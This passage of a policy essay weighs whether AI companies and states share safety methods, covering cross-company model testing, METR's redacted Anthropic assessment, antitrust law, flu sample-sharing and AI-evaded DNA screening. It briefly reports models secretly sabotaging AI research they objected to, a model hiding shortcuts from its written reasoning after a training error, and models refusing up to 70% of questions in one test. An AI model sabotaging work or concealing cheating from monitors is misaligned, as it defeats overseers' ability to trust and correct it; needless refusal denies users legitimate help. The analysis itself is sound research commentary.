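
According to the essay, most unpublished work probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a good paper takes months that a safety team could spend on the next model. Many improvements are minor engineering changes that nobody considers worth a paper, although together they may matter a great deal.

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to bypass the safeguards of a model already in use. Publishing early results may cause a false alarm. Models also learn from published text, so training on thousands of papers about AI systems that deceive their makers may make them more likely to behave that way. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has written about this risk but has said that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions.

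A company may lack the time to write a polished paper, but that is a poor explanation for refusing to answer a competitor's question or send a two-page note. The essay suggests that companies publish rough early findings, as some already do. The risk of misuse explains why a company withholds the details of an attack, but usually not why it withholds a training method that attackers can't use.

The best evidence would come from inside the companies. The essay proposes that outside auditors read all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify whether it shares the most important parts. Researchers could also track how often each company publishes safety papers and other papers. A drop in safety papers alone would be more suspicious than a drop in both, which would suggest general secrecy or lack of time.

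### What the companies do share

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities, and new abilities that could be dangerous, such as acting without human direction. The public description doesn't mention sharing ways to make models safer. A company could therefore warn the others that models were learning to deceive their testers but keep its remedy to itself. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding.

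The Forum's account of safeguards has a similar gap. It describes many kinds of classifiers and training methods, but it encourages members to share only threat models and risk assessments, and to do so voluntarily. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among proposals for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The information-sharing proposal covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons, but it also leaves out training methods.

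In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that the tests could work, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which made them less likely to state falsehoods but also less useful.

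The exercise worked much like coordinated disclosure, but each company still had to find its own remedy. Companies that compete for customers can evidently still check each other's models. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, but said it would keep allowing access for safety tests.

In 2026 Anthropic published results from more such tests, with examples of models secretly spoiling AI research they objected to, including one from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publishing a competitor's failures may win a company customers, so its commercial interest favours disclosure in this case.

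It is harder to find a commercial reason for a company to publish its own mistakes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one that Google made while training a model. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone relying on the written reasoning to catch cheating would have missed more of it.

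Another developer can use this warning with almost no effort, by checking that its own penalties don't affect the reasoning, and the warning does little to make a rival's model more capable. This makes it one of the easiest kinds of safety knowledge to share, so Google's openness about it is weak evidence of whether the company would share a method that improved its products. OpenAI had published a warning about the same danger in 2025, so Google was mostly confirming a known risk. Still, confirmation from a leading company's own training run is more persuasive than a small experiment, and Google had to admit a mistake to publish it.

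Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had apparently promised to the US government and at international summits. Google was more open a year and a half later. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers how well the safeguards resist attack. Outside pressure may have contributed to this change, although no public evidence proves it.

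Companies can also share secrets with an intermediary instead of with one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes in its *Progress Report* (2026) how it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could then publish conclusions about all four without giving any of them the others' data. METR was assessing risk, but an intermediary could use the same arrangement to notice that one company had solved a problem the others still had.

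### Whether competition law stands in the way

The Frontier Model Forum writes that companies must weigh "legal considerations" when they share information, but it does not name any law. It probably has competition law in mind. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Regulators become suspicious when competitors exchange prices, costs or future plans, and engineers discussing a classifier could easily end up sharing what it costs to run or when the next model will need it.

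Competition authorities have twice acted against carmakers over agreements about pollution controls. In the 1950s the large American manufacturers agreed to share patents on devices that reduced pollution. The US government sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing over the devices and to delay installing them. The manufacturers settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was lawful, including agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

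By analogy, AI companies can probably share a safety method, but they would run a legal risk if they also agreed not to use a better one. Agreeing to delay new models until every company has adopted a safeguard is legally riskier than sharing the safeguard, because the delay limits what customers can buy. The law may therefore obstruct the strongest kind of cooperation, in which companies do both.

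The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, if Congress has renewed it, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings about cyberattacks and defences against them. Information about a trick that hackers use to make a model write malicious code might qualify, but a method for training models not to cheat probably wouldn't. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In 2014, the department told one company that it did not intend to challenge a proposed platform for sharing information about cyberattacks.

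Antitrust law explains companies' reluctance to share safety methods privately much better than it explains their decision not to publish them. The law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company can publish a method on its own initiative without any agreement.

### Evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment

In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities may emerge before anyone has safeguards for them. Anthropic let METR interview staff and see data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models.

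METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

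Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic left the main conclusions in place but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It gave capability spillover as its reason, telling METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

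Part of that claim is easy to believe. Figures on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to each stage of training could show a rival which methods were working and save it months of experiments. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. A rival could use this too, since it could work on some of the obstacles identified. But a government could use the same analysis to estimate how much time it has to prepare, so the evidence most useful to the public may also be the most useful to competitors.

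Other information would have helped the public more than it would have helped any rival. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

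Anthropic's doubts about this number seem unlikely to help anyone train a better model, but they did matter to people judging the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The redactions don't neatly fit the definition of withholding a mitigation. Competitors mostly lose a way to move faster, which is a capability rather than a protection, and the public loses evidence about a danger. Anthropic's motive may also be mixed. It has a lead to protect, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and someone who wants AI to advance more slowly has a sincere reason not to speed up competitors.

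An outside reviewer can sometimes judge whether such redactions are justified. METR (2025) read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR also received an unredacted version of a later report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But reviewers don't always assess redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, states that METR did not examine whether omitting the non-public evidence was appropriate.

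Lawmakers have started asking to see the evidence. In Britain, the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full November assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence.

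The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Spillover is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors and out of anything they can read. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the remaining danger is a leak, which Anthropic could not undo. The company could reduce that danger by letting members read the report in a closed room without taking copies, but its letter offered no confidential access.

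## What biosecurity learned about sharing samples, vaccines and screening fixes

Byrne's committee had little to offer Anthropic in exchange for the missing evidence. In public health, countries that need vaccines sometimes have more to bargain with, because vaccine makers must get virus samples from the places where people are falling ill. Biologists have also had to decide how to publish findings that could help someone cause an outbreak, and in one recent case they waited to describe a weakness in screening until they had fixed it.

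### Indonesia stops sending samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so laboratories around the world send samples to a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated since 1952. The network's main laboratories check whether a virus is becoming more dangerous and prepare strains that manufacturers can use for vaccines. In the early 2000s, manufacturers got these strains free and sold the vaccines to whoever could pay.

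H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from it than any other country. Its government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Nobody had asked for Indonesia's permission, although WHO's guidance at the time said laboratories in its network needed that permission before passing a sample to outsiders.

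Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, stopped the shipments. She objected that Indonesians could supply the virus and then go without the vaccine. In 2006 the world's factories made about 350 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine for more than six billion people, and rich countries had signed contracts that put them first in line for any pandemic vaccine. She also argued that the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gives states rights over their genetic resources, including viruses.

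Her critics replied that the convention's drafters had plants and animals in mind. They also said she was endangering everyone, Indonesians included. Without fresh samples, WHO could not tell whether the virus had begun to spread more easily between people or whether the vaccine strains still matched it.

Indonesia's refusal meets the test for strategic advantage, because Indonesia would have lost its bargaining power if manufacturers had found an equally good strain elsewhere. But it wanted protection for its own people and had no interest in leaving others unprotected. Unlike an intelligence agency that keeps a zero-day, it offered to resume sharing on better terms.

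The refusal led WHO's members to negotiate, but they took four years to agree. Meanwhile, Indonesia shared samples only sporadically, and in 2009 a different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance. Several promised to donate about a tenth of their supplies, and WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but many arrived after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

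### Samples in exchange for a share of the vaccine

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to send samples of any flu virus that might cause a pandemic to WHO's laboratory network. A manufacturer that wants those samples must first sign a contract with WHO.

A vaccine maker must choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. It can also donate antiviral drugs or reserve them for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Finally, it can license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either for a fair royalty or for free.

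The 10% applies to vaccine as the factory produces it. If a factory made 40 million doses a month, WHO would get 4 million in the first month, while the home country was still vaccinating its nurses. In 2009, WHO relied on donations and had to wait until governments decided they could spare doses.

Companies that use the network also owe a combined total of about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the members made the deal. WHO spends most of this money on laboratories and preparations in countries that need them, and keeps the rest for emergencies.

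WHO distributes its share of doses according to need, not in proportion to the samples each country sends. A country that has never had a case of H5N1 can therefore benefit, and one with many cases has no reason to hold out for better terms. The parties also sign before anyone knows where the next pandemic will start. A manufacturer would probably demand much more once governments were competing for its doses.

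The framework covers physical samples but not genetic sequences. In 2013 Chinese scientists posted the sequence of another bird flu virus, H7N9, and vaccine developers started building a vaccine strain from it before any sample reached them. A company that works from a sequence in this way may owe WHO nothing. The contracts are also untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011.

### What governments did when vaccines were short

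The next pandemic came from a coronavirus, which the framework did not cover. Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020, and companies used it to design vaccines they had no obligation to share.

WHO and its partners set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for all countries. Richer governments supported it but also made their own deals with manufacturers. By mid-November 2020, governments and COVAX had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, roughly half of them for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's people. In January 2021, WHO's director-general complained that 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had administered 25.

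Advance purchases have a reasonable defence. Buyers paid before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and their money helped build factories and run trials, which increased the eventual supply. But poorer countries could not afford to take the same risk. The defence also does little to justify ordering several times as many doses as a country had people, except as insurance against some vaccines failing.

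Export limits also undermined the promises already made. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the country stopped most vaccine exports for about half a year. The European Union required manufacturers to get permission to export, and in March 2021 Italy used this rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that.

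A manufacturer's contract with WHO cannot make a government let doses out of the country. The promise of 10% therefore depends on a state that may not have signed anything. AI companies' promises to help foreign defenders have the same weakness. In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 because of a US government order, whatever their contracts said. Making vaccines in many countries reduces this risk, which is one reason the 2011 list includes licences.

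Some countries also suffered for being open. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa quickly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, Omicron. Within days, many governments banned flights from southern Africa. If governments expect to be punished for reporting a danger, they have a reason to delay reporting the next one they find.

### The 2025 agreement and its missing annex

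In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which extends the bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A factory making 40 million doses a month would aim to provide WHO with 8 million, at least 4 million of them free.

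The 20% is a target, while the 10% is a minimum. The minimum is no higher than the flu framework's donation option, but under that framework a manufacturer could avoid donating vaccine by choosing two other commitments.

None of this is in force. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, countries can sign the agreement only after WHO's members adopt an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. Sixty countries must then ratify it. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and has since left WHO, though an American manufacturer could still sign a contract.

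The members missed their first deadline for the annex. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that on 22 May they gave themselves another year. In July the African countries and the European Union each proposed a system. Both proposals include a network of laboratories that WHO would coordinate, existing databases of genetic sequences, and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, on what terms holders may pass them on, and when a user starts to owe something in return.

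That last disagreement concerns the gap that H7N9 exposed. If the duty begins when a company receives a sample, a company can avoid it by working from a sequence. But if it begins when anyone downloads a sequence, thousands of researchers who will never make a vaccine may have to register or sign something first, which could slow research.

The negotiators also disagree about the contracts. Buder explains that the annex could contain complete standard contracts, or set minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. Standard contracts would protect poorer countries from weak deals, while individual ones could reflect what a company makes and how much. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, says negotiators were also discussing in September whether to exclude flu viruses.

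WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target, after another round in November. That would be 20 years after Indonesia's refusal. The members agreed on the percentages relatively quickly but still have not settled who owes them and when.

### What a bargain over AI defences could contain

In AI, the closest equivalent to a virus sample is information that a developer needs to build a defence and cannot easily produce itself. A hospital that has suffered an AI-assisted attack has records of how the attacker got in. A business whose AI model quietly cheated on a task has the transcript. Under a bargain like the flu framework, the hospital and the business would have a claim on whatever the developer made from this material, such as a patch, a better safeguard or early use of a model that finds flaws.

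The developer could also require recipients to install fixes promptly, report new attacks, protect the tool from theft and refrain from using it against others. Anthropic's Glasswing partners accepted a loose version of this when they agreed to share, as far as they could, what they learned.

Reserving a percentage would make sense for anything scarce. Suppose an AI company has enough computers and reviewers to check 1,000 programs a day with a new model. A 10% rule would give 100 of those checks, from the first day, to organisations that an outside body had chosen by need. The small firm that writes a hospital's booking system might then get a check. Anthropic and OpenAI have already provided large amounts of free use, but each decides how much to give and who gets it, as governments did with their spare vaccine in 2009.

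Only one person can use a dose of vaccine, but two companies can use the same training method without either having less of it. Sharing a tenth of a method, as a manufacturer might share a tenth of its doses, would be meaningless. A government that keeps doses can say that its own people need them, while a company that keeps a method to itself has to give another reason, such as competition or the danger of misuse. The case for sharing is therefore stronger for methods than for doses.

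Bargaining over a method is harder, though. A manufacturer can deliver vaccine month by month and stop if the other side breaks its promises. A company cannot take back a method it has explained, so it has to get what it wants in return beforehand or trust the recipient to provide it later.

Copying a method also takes more than permission. In October 2020 Moderna, an American vaccine maker, said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach others how to make the vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company, made a laboratory batch of a similar vaccine without Moderna's help in early 2022, more than a year after Moderna's went on sale. An AI company that publishes a short paper on a safety method but does not answer questions about it could similarly leave rivals to work out the details themselves.

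Most contributors of AI data would also have less bargaining power than Indonesia had. Indonesia held strains that nobody else could supply, but a hospital with records of an attack is usually one of many victims, so the developer can do without its records. Contributors would have to bargain as a group, before handing anything over. Once the records are public, the developer can use them without owing anything, as vaccine makers could with the coronavirus genome.

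### Two flu papers, and a plan nobody carried out

In 2011 two teams found ways to make H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Others feared that somebody would use the teams' papers as instructions.

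In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The government would set up a way to give those details to people who needed them, such as public health officials and vaccine researchers. The journals *Science* and *Nature* delayed the papers while officials tried to arrange this.

The officials had to decide who would keep the details, who would qualify to see them, and what would happen to a recipient who passed them on. American law made this harder. Export rules generally exempt research that its authors are free to publish, so a scientist might have needed a licence to email the details abroad once they became secret. A government agency holding them might also have had to release them under freedom of information law.

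The countries that most needed the findings had a particular claim to them because they had supplied the viruses. Fouchier's team started from an Indonesian virus, and Kawaoka's used part of a Vietnamese one. Withholding the results from those countries would have been a poor start for the flu framework, which WHO's members had adopted only months earlier.

Experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions, which made clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had feared. The board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June.

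The board probably had good reasons to change its mind about the papers themselves. But when it made the second decision, it knew that no system existed for the limited access it had proposed as a compromise. The practical choice was between publishing everything and publishing too little to help the people watching for the virus.

Delay could not help much either, because nobody in 2012 could fix the world's vulnerability to a new flu virus in a few months. It gave people time to argue and plan but left the danger about the same.

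### Repairing DNA screening before publishing the gap

A biologist who wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and screen the order with software, which mostly works by comparing the order with sequences already known to be dangerous, such as genes from smallpox.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that freely available AI programs can undermine this comparison by redesigning a harmful protein so that its code looks unfamiliar. The redesigned protein may still work, and the screening software misses some of the orders it should catch.

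The team handled the discovery much like a software flaw. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began in late 2023 with the poison ricin. They asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their screening software on thousands of redesigned versions that existed only as computer files. The software missed them. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft podcast that the team then told a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

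The researchers formed a confidential group with the companies and the makers of screening software. They extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, to make sure a fix for ricin would also catch other threats. The software makers then wrote updates, and the group measured the results.

Around July 2024, the group told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the gap and where to get the updated software. The consortium is an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries. The paper appeared in *Science* about 15 months later, in October 2025. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the team waited until companies had widely adopted the protections. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, a finder might have published after 90 days, but this group took about ten months to develop and test the repair.

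Keeping the flaw secret for so long created a risk that someone else would find it, because the AI programs were open to anyone. The risk was probably lower than for a comparable software flaw. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium's board, told NPR that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Software companies, by contrast, face attackers every day. The low number of known attempts is only partly reassuring, because one successful attempt could do great harm and companies can count only the orders their screening detects.

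Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies had little to gain from repairing only their own screening and leaving their competitors exposed. Customers choose a DNA supplier for its price, quality and speed, and better screening does not make the product more useful. If a competitor had supplied an attacker, the whole industry would probably have faced stricter rules. Diggans says in the podcast that companies in the consortium "might be diehard competitors", yet they develop screening practices together. This precedent fits misuse filters better than it fits AI training methods, because training methods that improve safety can also make a model more capable.

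### How much the update improved detection

The published figures describe two different sets of redesigned proteins, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Redesigned proteins | Before the updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|
| All variants tested | About 23% flagged by one tool | 72% flagged on average |
| Variants most likely to work | Not all tools caught them reliably | 97% flagged on average |

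The figures in the first row come from *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), which also reports that detection of some ricin variants had been zero. The 97% comes from a preliminary version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). The 23% is for a single tool and the 72% is an average across tools, so the difference between them isn't the average improvement.

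The 97% figure is more important because many of the redesigned proteins would probably have done nothing, and missing a harmless one does no damage. But nobody made any of the proteins, so the likely group was based on computer predictions. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them.

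Later laboratory work, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the AI programs tested may not yet be good enough to design proteins that both work and escape detection by the updated software. This makes the remaining gap less alarming, though the finding depends on what the AI programs could do at the time.

On average, about 3% of the most worrying designs still got through. A company's protection depends on which tool it uses and whether it has installed the update. Ticong notes that some DNA sellers do not screen orders at all. For a customer who wants to avoid screening, these sellers are a much larger gap than the 3%, and sharing the fix more widely cannot close it. Governments would have to require screening, or large buyers would have to refuse to deal with companies that don't do it.

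*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test of four of the updated tools. Two did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but different or upgraded versions of both did better. False alarms matter because staff have to examine each flagged order, and a company that gets too many may start approving flagged orders without examining them carefully.

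The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI gets better at designing proteins. Its replacement would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and no software that could do this was ready for everyday use. The makers of screening software will have to keep patching it as the design programs improve, whereas a vendor that patches an ordinary software flaw is usually finished with it. Tessa Alexanian, one of the researchers, wants a permanent channel so that, before a paper comes out, AI developers can warn the people who must respond. In 2023 the warning reached the right people partly because Horvitz had contacts at the White House and in the industry.

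### Who may see what the paper left out

Other scientists cannot check a study if its most important data are secret, but publishing them could help somebody evade the screening. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations. Some wanted everything published so that scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted more restraint.

The team adopted a version of what the American board had suggested in 2011. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the data and software. Microsoft describes several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Scientists who want access must give their name, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy.

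This plan got further than the 2011 plan for fairly ordinary reasons. The researchers designed the system while preparing the paper, so the journal did not have to wait for a government to create one. A private body holds the files, so they are not subject to requests under US freedom of information law. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work indefinitely and set out a procedure for transferring the files to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

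The arrangement also allows the release of material once the danger has passed. The companies that found the encryption weaknesses of 2026 have announced no similar arrangement. An outside body could hold their methods too, but it would need much stronger protection against theft, because an attack on widely used encryption would be worth far more to a spy agency than a list of redesigned toxins.

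An outside committee can still decide unfairly. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes similar controls for the AI programs that design proteins. It would set stricter conditions for riskier programs but would balance security against fair access. These aims can conflict, because a reviewer can easily check a professor at a famous university, while a scientist at a small public laboratory in Indonesia may have more use for the data and fewer people to vouch for her. If the committee treats a well-known employer as the main proof of good intentions, the countries that complained in 2007 about sending samples and getting no vaccine will have a similar complaint about the data.

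## Sharing safeguards with a rival state

A committee that controls access to sensitive data can turn away scientists it doesn't trust, but a state that shares safeguards with a rival is by definition helping a government it distrusts. Governments have nonetheless shared safeguards for nuclear weapons with rivals, and in 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed doing something similar with AI.

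### When a rival's accident is also one's own

A state can have entirely selfish reasons to help a rival. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders in 1962, it would have landed in America or Europe, and the Americans would probably have fired back. Locks on Soviet warheads therefore protected Americans. Similarly, if a Chinese company lost control of an AI model that could break into computers and copy itself, the model could reach American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones.

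Suppose state A thinks its rival, B, has a 4% chance of such an accident in the next ten years, and that the accident would do A 500 units of damage. A's expected loss is 20 units. A safeguard that halved B's risk would reduce that loss by 10 units, so even if A doesn't care about B's citizens, it should share the safeguard as long as any secrets or advantage it would lose by sharing are worth less than 10 units.

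A gains less from sharing a safeguard if the damage from an accident stays in B. If an AI accident blacked out only B's power grid, A might lose 5 units through reduced trade, and halving the risk would reduce A's expected loss by just 0.1 units. A government hostile to B might even welcome the blackout. The case for sharing is also weaker if A can protect itself at home, or if B would soon invent the safeguard anyway.

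In Moore and colleagues' stockpiling model, a state that kept a flaw secret gained exactly what its vulnerable rival lost. A state makes no such gain from an accident that crosses borders, so a government needs some other reason to refuse to share a safeguard against such accidents. There are three plausible reasons.

### How help could backfire

A safeguard can reveal secrets about whatever it protects. An engineer who fits a lock inside a warhead has to know how the warhead works, and a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons shows which questions matter. The recipient may also have to reveal its own weaknesses to the state sharing the safeguard.

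Capability spillover is a bigger worry between states than between companies because the advantage at stake may be military. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of spillover. Joint safety research might make everyone's AI more capable, or it might help the rival more than the leading state. The leading state has more reason to fear the second.

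How much a state gains by withholding a safeguard from a rival depends partly on how long its lead lasts. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that states give up safety rules for an advantage that soon disappears, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads are that short, withholding a safeguard protects little. But even a lead of a few months can matter in cybersecurity, where it gives the leader time to patch its own software or attack a rival's.

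The remaining objection is that B may take more risks once it is safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, so the equipment saved lives overall.

Suppose B lets an AI model work unsupervised on ten large projects a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident. A then gives B a monitoring tool that halves the risk per project.

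| | Projects a year | Risk per project | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| With the tool, same behaviour | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| With the tool, more projects | 25 | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The tool works as promised in both of the lower rows, but B is still more dangerous with 25 projects than it was before A helped. The break-even point is about 20 projects, twice the original number.

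Whether B would go that far depends on what was limiting it. If its officials held back because they feared an accident, the tool removes that reason. If B lacked the computers to run more projects, the tool doesn't change that, and nearly all of the safety gain remains. A could also ask B to limit unsupervised projects in return for the tool, but A would need some way to check that B complied.

### What models of a technology race predict

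*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines a more extreme situation, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

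Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, a follower whose capability trails the leader's by Δ can overtake only by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower's safety level is also its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − e) × s, where 1 − e is the value it places on a safe win by the leader, relative to 1 for its own. Overtaking is worth more whenever s is above Δ / e, so the leader cannot raise its safety level beyond that without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

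With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If shared research narrowed the lead to 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would rise to 50%. In this model, capability spillover endangers everyone because it makes the race closer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not study shared safeguards, but their model can easily include one. Suppose both teams receive a safeguard that halves the remaining danger, so that the chance of disaster at safety level s is (1 − s) / 2. Cutting corners is now less risky, and in each case below the follower will overtake if it can. The leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.3, where even a follower that takes no precautions cannot pass it.

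| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 35% |

The safeguard makes moderate rivals less safe because they respond by dropping other precautions. It halves the risk between bitter enemies, who had already dropped every precaution that lowered their chance of winning. A government might instead expect safeguards to be best shared with the friendlier rival.

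Trager, Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a related danger in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022). In their model, a discovery that reduces the resources needed for safety can lead competing developers to put the freed resources into performance, sometimes enough to raise the overall risk.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the race also became more dangerous, on average, as teams learned more about everyone's capabilities, including their own. That counts against technical exchanges, which tend to reveal how advanced each side is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that better information can also make a race safer, depending on the kind of race.

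These models leave out much that matters to a real government. In the 2013 model, the race happens once and has a single winner, and every precaution slows development. Real states can stop helping a rival that abuses the help, and some safeguards barely slow development. A state that receives such a safeguard has little to gain by dropping its other precautions unless it is in a race that a small lead would decide.

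### Locks, fences and warheads

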